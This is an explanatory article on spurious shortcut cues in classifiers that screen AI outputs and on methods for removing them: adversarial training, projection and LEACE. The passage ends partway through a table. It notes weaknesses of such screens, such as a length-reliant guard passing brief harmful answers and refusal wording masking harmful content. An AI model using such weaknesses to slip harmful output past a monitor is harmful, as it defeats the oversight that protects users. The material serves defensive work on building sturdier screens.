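# Removing spurious shortcut features from classifiers that screen AI outputs

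## What a spurious cue is and why classifiers learn it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a small number of categories, or labels. Developers train it on correctly labelled examples, and it can score well on them by relying on *spurious cues*, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on what the label records. The length of a text or the presence of a stock phrase can be such a cue. The classifier then fails on inputs where the cue no longer matches the label. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that seemed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens in the scans of different hospitals.

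Researchers try to remove such cues by training against them, editing the finished model, or changing the training data or objective. They have applied these methods to models that predict court decisions and, more recently, to classifiers that screen a language model's outputs.

### What an output screen does

An *output screen* is a classifier that reads an AI system's response and flags or blocks it if it appears harmful. Many screens are *guard models*, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that receives a single long text containing instructions, a safety policy that lists categories of harm (such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation), and the dialogue up to and including the response being judged. The guard returns a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe,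 along with the category of harm and whether the response is a refusal. Operators can choose a strict mode, which counts controversial responses as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe. A streaming version scores each token (a word or part of one) as the language model writes it, so that an operator can cut off the response before it is finished.

A screen can miss a harmful response, or it can raise a false alarm and withhold a harmless one. Developers often accept more false alarms to get fewer misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes this tradeoff for the classifiers that guard one of the company's language models. Anthropic deliberately set them to fire on some requests it knew were probably benign, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier fires,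 the request goes to a model with less biological capability, so a false alarm may give the user a weaker answer.

Screening outputs can raise those false alarms while preventing only a few harmful answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a guardrail called Jev and found that reviewing outputs reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 out of 720. The review blocked 13 responses, 6 of which were safe.

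In a typical screen, an *encoder* turns the text into a *representation*, a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns the representation into a probability for each label. The *loss* measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct labels. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, in many small steps. Each step uses the *gradient*, which gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The model is given texts and labels, but no explanation of why a label is right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing in such a task prevents a model from solving it with the wrong features.

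### Where spurious cues come from

A *core feature*, unlike a spurious cue, is relevant to what the label records. For the label "harmful", usable instructions for building a weapon are a core feature, while the word "bomb" by itself is a spurious cue. A guard that reacts to the word will flag the question "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) takes this example from a standard test for false alarms.

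Which features count as core depends on the task. In Steinmann and colleagues' example of landbird and waterbird photographs, a water background is spurious if the label records the kind of bird and core if it records the habitat. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, but Steinmann and colleagues object to this definition because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Their objection matters for output screens because a training set may contain no counterexample to a spurious correlation. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that refusal wording appeared almost exclusively with the "unharmful" label in two widely used training sets, but a response can contain both refusal wording and harmful content.

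Many cues come from a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the input text and the label and so creates a correlation between them. The Qwen team ran into a likely one while collecting data. Models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so the team had base models, which lack that training, write unsafe responses. The choice of model now affects how harmful a response is and also how it reads, and any mannerism of the base models can become a cue for "unsafe". (Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the cue itself; Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for the common cause.)

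In *reverse causation*, the label, or the judgement behind it, changes the text. For example, a reviewer who finds a response harmful might trim it to the offending passage before filing it. Short responses in the files are then more likely to be labelled harmful, because the verdict led to the trimming. A search for confounders alone will miss cues like this one, because no third factor causes the correlation.

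*Leakage* occurs when the input contains information that would not exist until after the outcome was known. A lender's model that predicts default from customer files will do extremely well if the files include letters from a debt collector, but much worse on new applicants, who have no such letters yet.

### A screen that measures length

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 responses to train an output screen. Of these, 500 are short, and all of them are harmless. The other 500 are long, and 450 of them are harmful. The rule "long means harmful" correctly classifies all the short responses and 450 of the long ones, for an accuracy of 95%.

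The rule ignores content, so it would miss every short harmful response, and a user could get harmful material past the screen by asking for a brief answer. The developer's own test would not reveal this problem. If the developer sets aside 200 of the 1,000 responses at random, the test set will hold roughly 100 short harmless responses, 90 long harmful ones and 10 long harmless ones. The rule will again score about 95%, because the test set comes from the same source as the training data and also contains no short harmful responses.

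Length is a realistic example of a spurious cue. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for discovering spurious cues in text classifiers, lists patterns that correlate with the label in a set of responses marked "chosen" or "rejected". In one part of the data, a length over 300 words predicted "rejected" with a precision of 0.82, and the phrase "In summary," with a precision of 0.92.

Other common measures reveal the rule no better than accuracy does. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, here 450 of 500, or 0.90. *Recall* is the share of harmful responses that the screen flags, here all 450, or 1.00. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.947. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 for each label. For the "harmless" label, the rule has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 500/550, so its F1 is 0.952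 and the macro-F1 is 0.950.

Macro-F1 is useful when one label is rare. If only 50 of 1,000 responses were harmful, a screen that labeled every response harmless would be 95% accurate. Its F1 would be 0.974 for "harmless" and zero for "harmful", so its macro-F1 would be only 0.49. But macro-F1 does not reveal a cue that works for both labels, as length does here.

Dividing the data by both label and cue exposes the cue. A *group* is the set of examples with the same label and the same cue value, and *worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

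| Group | Responses | Correct under "long means harmful" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Long, harmful | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Long, harmless | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Short, harmful | 0 | none to test | unknown |

Worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%, while average accuracy is 95%. Real classifiers show a smaller gap. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on several standard benchmarks. On CivilComments, a text classification benchmark, average accuracy was 90.6% and worst-group accuracy was 53.3%. On the photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, average accuracy was 88.8% and worst-group accuracy was 32.2%.

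The measure works only if someone has thought to record length and every group has members. The last row of the table would matter most in use, but it can't be filled in from these 1,000 responses. If a developer wrote or collected enough new responses to have 250 in each group, the rule's accuracy would drop to 50%, no better than chance.

### Why training finds the cue first

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, helps explain why training settles on length even though harmful content predicts the label perfectly and length only 95% of the time. Under this loss, each example pulls on the model's output with a force equal to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. At the start the model gives each label 50%, so each of the 1,000 responses pulls with a force of 0.5. A ready-made feature for harmful content would receive all of that pull, a total of 500. Length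 would receive 475 from the 950 responses that agree with it, less 25 from the 50 that contradict it, for a total of 450.

Harmful content should be the better feature by this measure, but the encoder has to build that feature out of many words and their relations. Length or a stock phrase is available almost immediately, so the weights that carry the cue grow first.

Now suppose the model has learned only length. It predicts with near certainty that short responses are harmless, so they exert almost no pull. It gives long responses a 90% chance of being harmful, the best estimate length alone allows. The 450 long harmful responses each pull with 0.1, or 45 in total, and the 50 long harmless ones each pull with 0.9, also 45 in total. These pulls cancel for the length feature, so its weight stops changing. For the harmful-content feature, they add up to 90, which is less than a fifth of the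 original 500 and comes entirely from long responses.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points are shifted slightly so that a narrow gap opens between the classes, the network uses only the horizontal position. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting restored the curved boundary. The same paper notes that starvation can be harmless or even helpful if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as it was in training, since it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that may be noise, but it is doubtful that an output screen meets that condition.

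Training examples that contradict a spurious cue may not teach a model the core feature, because the model can memorise those examples instead. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with 1,000 training examples, each made up of 300 numbers. One number, the core feature, always gave the correct label. Another, the spurious cue, agreed with the label in about 90% of cases and was ten times as large. The rest were random noise. A linear model reached 100% accuracy in training. On new data, where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, and it was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model had used the cue where it worked and memorised the exceptions by their noise, which does not recur in new examples.

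This result is evidence against the common explanation that models use cues because cues add information, since the cue here added none. However, the researchers assumed the tenfold scale to imitate cues that networks learn early. The experiment shows what happens when a cue is that easy to learn, but it doesn't measure how often real cues are.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, come closer to deriving from a cue's form how easy it is to learn. In their model, the label depends on whether two input values differ (the core feature), so neither value predicts the label by itself. A third value, the cue, agrees with the label in most examples. They prove that a small two-layer network learns the cue first and exponentially fast, and that the cue then suppresses the core feature. As the inputs grow longer, accuracy tends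 to 1 on examples that fit the cue and to 0 on those that contradict it, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature without the cue.

The training algorithm has some effect on how much a classifier relies on a spurious cue. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that, on artificial data with simple cues and complex core features, classifiers trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the cue. Those trained with Adam, a popular alternative that adapts the step size for each weight, made more use of the core features. But Adam made no difference in the two-class example in *Gradient Starvation*, so switching to it is not a reliable fix.

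The share of exceptions probably matters more. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof applies only when that share shrinks towards zero. When they held it fixed at a high enough level in simulations, the network relied on the cue more at first, then less, and came to rely more on the core feature. It ended up classifying both the exceptions and the other examples correctly, although it never completely stopped using the cue.

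With 50 exceptions among the 500 long responses, the screen in the worked example might also learn to tell harmful long responses from harmless ones. It would then classify all 1,000 examples correctly, and its worst-group accuracy would be 100% over the three groups that have members. It could still pass every short harmful response, because the rules "harmful" and "long and harmful" give the same labels on all its training data.

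## Training against a known cue with an adversary

A developer who knows that length is a spurious cue can record the length of every training response and train the screen not to depend on it. *Adversarial training* does this with a second classifier, the *discriminator*, which tries to predict the cue from the encoder's representation. Training adjusts the encoder so that the first classifier can predict the label but the discriminator cannot predict the cue. If no discriminator could tell short responses from long ones, no classifier using the same representation could rely on length either. In practice, training may not fully achieve this. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that the cue can remain after training.

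### One training step

The encoder turns one of the 450 long harmful responses from the worked example into a representation, which both the classifier and the discriminator take as input. Suppose the classifier assigns "harmful" a probability of 70% and the discriminator assigns "long" a probability of 80%. The cross-entropy loss for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so the classifier's loss (the task loss) is 0.357 and the discriminator's loss is 0.223.

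Training then backpropagates each loss. The gradient of the task loss changes the classifier and the encoder so that the same response would get more than 70% for "harmful". The gradient of the discriminator's loss changes the discriminator so that it would give "long" more than 80%. If this second gradient passed into the encoder unchanged, it would make length even easier to read from the representation. *Gradient reversal* flips the gradient's sign where it enters the encoder, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes length harder to detect.

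Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced this device in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They placed an extra layer with no weights between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, where λ (lambda) is a positive number that the developer chooses. No mathematical function behaves this way, since a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1, so Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function". It is still easy to program, and the rest of the training code does not change. After training, the developer can discard the discriminator, so the finished screen works without a record of length.

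### The objective

With several cues, numbered by k, the encoder and the classifier together minimise

L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), zₖ)

while each discriminator Dₖ minimises its own loss, L(Dₖ(F(x)), zₖ).

Here x is the text, F is the encoder, F(x) is the representation, C is the classifier and y is the correct label. Dₖ is the discriminator for cue k, and zₖ is the cue's actual value in the text. L is the loss. Each λₖ sets how much hiding cue k counts relative to predicting the label, and Σₖ sums the terms over all cues. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses this objective for models that predict court decisions.

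For the long harmful response, with length as the only cue and λ = 0.5, the expression equals 0.357 − 0.5 × 0.223 = 0.245. It falls if the classifier does better or the discriminator does worse.

The discriminator and the encoder are trained to move the same quantity in opposite directions, so the goal is a *saddle point* rather than a minimum. At a saddle point, neither one can improve its own result by changing only its own weights.

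The cue is gone only when the discriminator can do no better than guess. A very high discriminator loss doesn't show this. If the encoder changed so that the discriminator labelled every long response short and every short response long, the loss would be high, but anyone could recover the length by swapping the two labels, and the discriminator would soon learn to do so. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, prove a version of this criterion for a discriminator that reads the classifier's output. If the best possible discriminator has a loss equal to the *entropy* of the cue, which is the loss from knowing only how common each value is, then the output is independent of the cue. With 500 short and 500 long responses, the entropy is 0.693 and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

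### What lambda does

For example, a single encoder weight might control how strongly the representation encodes length. In one training step, the task gradient might raise this weight by 0.6, because length helps predict the label, and the discriminator's gradient would raise it by 0.8, because the discriminator has to predict length. Reversal changes the 0.8 to −0.8λ.

With λ = 0.5, the change is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The encoder still comes to represent length more strongly, but more slowly than it would without the discriminator. With λ = 1, the change is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the weight shrinks. The change is zero at λ = 0.75. A developer can therefore add a discriminator that trains normally and still end up with a screen that measures length.

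The discriminator's gradient reaches the encoder through the discriminator's own weights, so it has little or no value to the encoder until the discriminator has learned to use the representation. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ from 0 towards 1 during training. They used an untuned schedule, λ = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

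Zhang and colleagues change the update by removing the part of the task gradient that lies along the discriminator's gradient, then adding the reversed pull. In the one-weight example, both gradients lie along the same line, so this removes the task gradient's entire 0.6. Only the reversed pull is left, and at λ = 0.5 it lowers the weight by 0.4, whereas plain reversal would raise it by 0.2. In a real encoder with millions of weights, most of the task gradient would usually point in other directions and remain.

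Published versions also differ in where they put λ. In the later paper *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies the gradient by −1, and λ multiplies the discriminator's loss. The encoder receives the same gradient either way, but under plain gradient descent, putting λ in the loss also multiplies the discriminator's own learning rate by λ. T.Y.S.S and colleagues write λ into the loss and also describe a layer that multiplies by −λ. Taken literally, this would apply λ twice, so a value of 0.5 would act as 0.25, but their main objective applies it once.

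### From images to text

Ganin and Lempitsky removed a cue in order to make a classifier trained on labelled images from one source work on unlabelled images from another. The cue was the image's source, which their discriminator was trained to predict. In one experiment, the labelled images were standard handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were similar digits blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained only on the plain digits classified 57.5% of the blended ones correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on blended digits with their correct labels. The method failed on a harder transfer, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

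Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, applied gradient reversal to text to find words associated with an outcome regardless of the circumstances, such as words in course descriptions associated with high enrolment in any subject. Their encoder fed discriminators that predicted the circumstances and classifiers that predicted the outcome. The reversal layer multiplied the gradient by −1, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1 for every cue.

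On 141,753 course offerings at Stanford University, ordinary regression picked out words such as "programming" and "chemical", which mostly identify the subject. The adversarial method picked out "future", "guest" and "eating", and its word lists most improved predictions already based on the circumstances. But on 189,486 complaints about financial products, a different method in the same paper best balanced predicting the outcome with avoiding the cues. That method first predicts the outcome from the circumstances alone, then uses the text to improve the prediction.

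### Updating in turn or all at once

Generative adversarial networks usually train an image generator and a discriminator against each other in turns. The developer freezes the generator while the discriminator learns, then switches, and repeats. The same procedure works for removing a cue, with the encoder in place of the generator. Taking turns gives the discriminator time to catch up before each change to the encoder, but the developer has to decide how many steps each side gets.

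T.Y.S.S and colleagues chose gradient reversal because it updates everything in one pass. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) compares it with the original procedure for training a related adversarial method. That procedure took three steps per round and had a setting for how often to repeat one of them. Gradient reversal took one step, removed the setting and trained faster, and the resulting model labelled the regions of an image about as well.

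Gradient reversal gives the encoder a weak training signal when the discriminator is confident and correct. If the discriminator gives a long response a 99% chance of being long, the cross-entropy gradient at its logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. The reversed gradient reaching the encoder is correspondingly weak, even though this is when length is easiest to detect. Ganin and Lempitsky describe an alternative in which the encoder minimises a second loss, computed as though the long response were short, which raises the magnitude to 0.99. They expected this to help early in training but saw no significant improvement in their experiments.

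### Fitting the discriminator to the cue

Length has only two values in the worked example, but many cues have more. T.Y.S.S and colleagues built three kinds of discriminator, each a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and tested each kind alone and all three together.

For a cue with several categories, the discriminator assigns a probability to each category. In the court data, the category was the country that a case was against. For an output screen, it could be the model that wrote the response. This matters if one kind of model wrote the unsafe examples, as in the Qwen team's data collection.

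For length, they sorted documents into bins by number of sentences, and the discriminator predicted the bin. The width of the bins affects how much information about length the encoder has to remove. If one bin holds everything over 300 words, the encoder isn't penalised for representing 310-word and 900-word responses differently. Very narrow bins contain few examples each, and cross-entropy treats a guess one bin away as no better than a guess ten bins away. For product price, Pryzant and colleagues avoided bins by predicting the price as a number, with squared error as the loss.

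For a list of words or phrases, the discriminator makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each one, because one text can contain several of them. A screen's list might include "In summary," and common refusal phrases. Rare phrases are difficult to train against this way. If a phrase occurs in 2% of responses, a discriminator that always predicts "absent" is right 98% of the time, so it can gain little accuracy by learning to detect traces of the phrase in the representation.

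When several discriminators run in parallel, their reversed gradients add up. Suppose a discriminator for a stock phrase would raise the weight from the earlier example by 0.5, because long responses tend to contain the phrase. With λ = 0.5 for both cues, the total change is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the weight shrinks, whereas it would have grown with either discriminator alone.

Separate discriminators can still miss information about combinations of cues. Suppose that half of all responses are long, half contain the stock phrase, and the two features are independent. The representation could encode whether a response has exactly one of the two. That information doesn't help predict either feature on its own, so both discriminators would do no better than chance. A single discriminator that predicted which of the four combinations a response has would detect it.

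### Independence from the cue overall

Adversarial training can also remove information that the screen needs, because the discriminator uses anything that predicts length. In the 1,000 responses, every harmful response is long and 500 of the 550 harmless ones are short, so the correct labels alone predict length with 95% accuracy. The discriminator can therefore use harmful content, the core feature, to predict length, and reversal pushes that feature out of the representation along with length itself.

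If training succeeds completely, the screen's verdict is independent of length overall, so it flags the same share of short and long responses. Fairness researchers call this condition *demographic parity*. In the worked example, demographic parity caps accuracy at 55%.

To see why, suppose the screen flags the same share q of short and long responses. The short responses are all harmless, so every flag on them is a mistake and their error rate is q. Of the long responses, 90% are harmful, so flagging a share q of them gives an error rate of at least 0.9 − q. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.9. If q is above 0.9, the error rate on short responses alone exceeds 0.9. Short and long responses are equally common, so the average error rate is at least 0.45 and accuracy is at most 55%.

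A screen that flags nothing reaches this limit of 55% accuracy, since 550 of the 1,000 responses are harmless. A screen that flags all 450 harmful responses, plus 450 harmless short ones so that it flags long and short responses at the same rate, also reaches it. Neither screen is useful, and the original rule "long means harmful" scored 95% on the same data.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a classifier flags two groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the shares of each group that should be flagged, here 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. This holds for any encoder or training method, because the error rate within a group is at least the gap between the share the classifier flags and the share it should flag.

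The bound applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, so the loss in overall accuracy depends on how common each group is. If 900 responses are short and harmless and 100 are long, with 90 of the long ones harmful, a screen that flags nothing is 91% accurate overall but wrong on 90% of the long responses.

The screen can be more accurate if training removes only some of the information about length. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the bound that subtracts the *total variation distance* between the representations of the two groups, which is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap. With groups of equal size, the best possible discriminator has an accuracy of 50% plus half that distance, so in the worked example the cap on the screen's accuracy is five percentage points above the accuracy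 of the best discriminator. If that discriminator is right 75% of the time, the screen can be at most 80% accurate. The screen can be perfect only if a discriminator could predict length from the representation with at least 95% accuracy.

A classifier can still use the cue even when its scores are independent of it overall. Zhang and colleagues show this with simulated data in which each case belongs to group 0 or group 1. The model's inputs are the group and a noisy measurement that tends to be higher in group 1, and the label depends on the quantity being measured. Ordinary logistic regression gave both inputs a weight of about +0.7. Deleting the group from the inputs would not have made the predictions independent of it, because the measurement also carries information about the group. Training against a discriminator gave the measurement a weight of +0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6.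 The scores then had the same distribution in both groups, but cases with identical measurements received different scores if they belonged to different groups. An output screen trained this way could equalize its flag rates for short and long responses by being stricter with short responses than with long ones of the same content.

### Independence within each label

The alternative is to require the verdict to be independent of length within each class, harmful and harmless. Among harmless responses, the screen must flag the same share of short ones as long ones, and the same must hold among harmful responses. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this condition *equalized odds*. It allows the verdict to correlate with length, but only because the correct label does.

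A perfect classifier always meets this condition. It flags every harmful response and no harmless one, so its verdict doesn't vary with length among responses that share a label. In the worked example, it would flag all 450 long harmful responses and none of the 500 short or 50 long harmless ones. The rule "long means harmful" fails the condition because it flags all of the long harmless responses and none of the short harmless ones.

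Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for representations. If the two groups' representations have the same distribution within each label, every classifier that uses them satisfies equalized odds, and the lower bound on the two error rates drops to zero. A lower bound of zero allows for a good classifier but doesn't guarantee one, because the encoder must still keep the information that separates harmful outputs from harmless ones.

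The developer can train for this version by giving the discriminator the correct label as an extra input. Zhang and colleagues do this, as does *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018), which applies the idea to predicting whether offenders will reoffend. In both, the discriminator's other input is the classifier's output rather than its representation. Removing the cue from the output is easier, since an output screen's score may be a single number, but the cue remains available to any other classifier that later uses the same encoder.

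Giving the discriminator the label as an extra input changes what counts as success. It can now guess "short" for harmless responses and "long" for harmful ones, and in the worked example it would be right 95% of the time using the label alone. Its loss would be 0.168, compared with 0.693 for a discriminator with no information. A developer who saw 95% accuracy might conclude that the method had failed, even though the screen revealed nothing about length beyond what the label does.

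Zhao and colleagues instead use one discriminator for each label. They also replace the ordinary loss with the *balanced error rate*, which adds the error rates on the two groups regardless of their sizes. Among the 550 harmless responses, a discriminator that always answers "short" is 91% accurate. Its balanced error rate is 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a coin toss, so to do better it has to learn to recognise the 50 long responses. In their experiments on balanced data, this method was more accurate than earlier methods for learning fair representations. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalised the error rates between groups, but doing so reduced its accuracy.

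A model can also reach equal error rates partly by making more errors. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the cue.

| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners wrongly predicted to earn more | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| High earners the model missed | 44.9% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 43.5% |

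Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, but most of the first gap closed because the model made more mistakes about women, and nearly all of the second closed because it missed more high-earning men. A developer of an output screen would need to check whether training had reduced false alarms on long responses or added them on short ones.

The training was also unstable. Without adjustment, the models often ended closer to overall independence than to independence within each label. Zhang and colleagues got better results by increasing the discriminator's weight and reducing the step size throughout training, but they still describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

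Even a stable training run could not fix the screen in the worked example, because the data contain no short harmful responses. The discriminator for the "harmful" label would receive only long responses, so it would have no difference in length to detect. A classifier that flags only responses that are both long and harmful gives the same verdicts on these data as a perfect classifier, so both pass the within-label test. Requiring verdicts to be independent of length overall would rule out both. The developer would have to add short harmful responses to the training data before a discriminator could distinguish the two classifiers.

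## Erasing a cue from a trained model, and why removal can fail

Adversarial training changes the encoder, which takes a lot of compute when the encoder is a large language model. *Erasure* leaves the encoder unchanged and edits each representation before the final layer, so that a discriminator can no longer predict the cue from it. The edit is often a single matrix multiplication, and the developer needs a record of the cue only while computing the matrix.

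### Projecting out a direction

A linear discriminator for length multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and answers "long" if the products add up to more than zero. The weights form a vector w, and only the part of the representation that lies along w affects the answer. Erasure by projection subtracts that part:

x′ = x − [(w · x) ÷ (w · w)] w

Here x is the original representation and x′ is the edited one. The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The discriminator's total for x′ is always zero, so the discriminator gives every response the same answer. The vectors whose total is zero make up the discriminator's *null space*.

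Other directions may still carry the cue. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) address this in *Null It Out* with *iterative null-space projection* (INLP). They train a new linear discriminator on the edited representations, project again, and repeat until no linear discriminator does better than always guessing the more common value. For a cue with two values, each round removes one dimension. After the last round, the developer retrains the final layer on the edited representations.

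Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors (representations of single words), with gender association as the cue. A linear discriminator initially distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Suppose the developer of the earlier screen has collected some short harmful responses and now has 1,000 responses in four groups. The encoder turns each response into two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful content and −1 for harmless content. The second is the word count minus 500, divided by 100.

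| Group | Responses | Words | Representation | After projection along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, harmful | 400 | 600 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Short, harmless | 400 | 400 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Long, harmless | 100 | 800 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Short, harmful | 100 | 200 | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A discriminator with weights w = (1, 1) adds the two numbers and classifies a response as long if the sum is positive, which is correct for all 1,000 responses. For a long harmless response, x = (−1, 3), so w · x = −1 + 3 = 2. Since w · w is also 2, the projection subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (−2, 2).

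The long harmful and short harmless responses, 800 of the 1,000, end up at the same point, so no screen can tell them apart. The best possible accuracy at detecting harm falls from 100% to 60%. A discriminator can still predict length with 60% accuracy, so INLP would run another round, which would move every response to (0, 0).

A discriminator with weights (0, 1), which uses only length, would also have been right every time, and projecting along its direction would have left content untouched. But INLP would still have removed content in the next round, because content alone predicts length for 80% of these responses.

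### LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replace the repeated training with a formula. They prove that a linear classifier can predict the cue no better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the cue.

Part of the proof uses the fact that a linear discriminator's average output over all long responses equals its output for their average representation. If long and short responses have the same average representation, the discriminator's average output is therefore the same for both. Under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing the outputs for each group with their average never increases the expected loss, so a constant output does at least as well as the discriminator.

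The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average representation. W *whitens* the data, which means that it rescales the representation so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions that vary with the cue after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE thus isolates the part of the representation that varies with the cue, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. Among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and an added constant, and that equalise the averages, this one changes the representations least in mean squared distance.

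In the worked example, the average long response is (0.6, 1.4) and the average short response is (−0.6, −1.4). The sum of the two numbers identifies length perfectly here, so the formula simply subtracts from each response the average for its length. Long harmful responses move to (0.4, −0.4), short harmless ones to (−0.4, 0.4), long harmless ones to (−1.6, 1.6) and short harmful ones to (1.6, −1.6). The long and short averages are now both (0, 0). A screen that flags responses whose first number is positive still classifies every response correctly.

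However, the first number still reveals length. A response is long if that number is 0.4 or −1.6, and short if it is −0.4 or 1.6. A small neural network could learn this rule and predict length with 100% accuracy. Even the linear rule "positive means long" is right for 80% of the responses. Training with cross-entropy would not find that linear rule, because the rule's large errors on the 200 exceptions cancel its gains on the other 800 responses. The guarantee applies to a linear discriminator's loss and doesn't limit its accuracy. Erasure also makes a linear screen's average score equal for short and long responses, but the screen can still flag them at different rates. The screen above flags 80% of long responses and 20% of short ones.

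The averages match exactly only on the data used to compute the formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear discriminator tested on that same data will perform at chance by construction, so the test provides no evidence about new data.

LEACE does much less damage than INLP when a cue has many values. In one experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags from BERT, a language model often used as an encoder. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. *Mean projection*, another single-step method, removes the direction between the two class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that it protected against linear discriminators about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

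Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Retraining the final layer, which is part of INLP, can therefore undo much of the benefit even when the linear guarantee holds.

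### Testing with a fresh discriminator

Adversarial training has no comparable guarantee, so developers often judge it by the discriminator's accuracy. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether the cue is really gone when that accuracy stays at 50%.

They trained encoders on Twitter messages for two tasks: telling whether an emoji deleted from the message had been positive or negative, and telling whether the message had mentioned another user. The cue was the message author's race, gender or age, with automatic labels of African-American and Standard American English as a proxy for race. They balanced the data so that every combination of label and cue was equally common and guessing the cue would be right half the time.

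Each encoder was trained with gradient reversal until its discriminator's accuracy was near 50%. A new discriminator with the same architecture was then trained on the same messages to predict the cue from the frozen encoder's representations.

| Task and cue | Fresh discriminator, ordinary encoder | Fresh discriminator, adversarially trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
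| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

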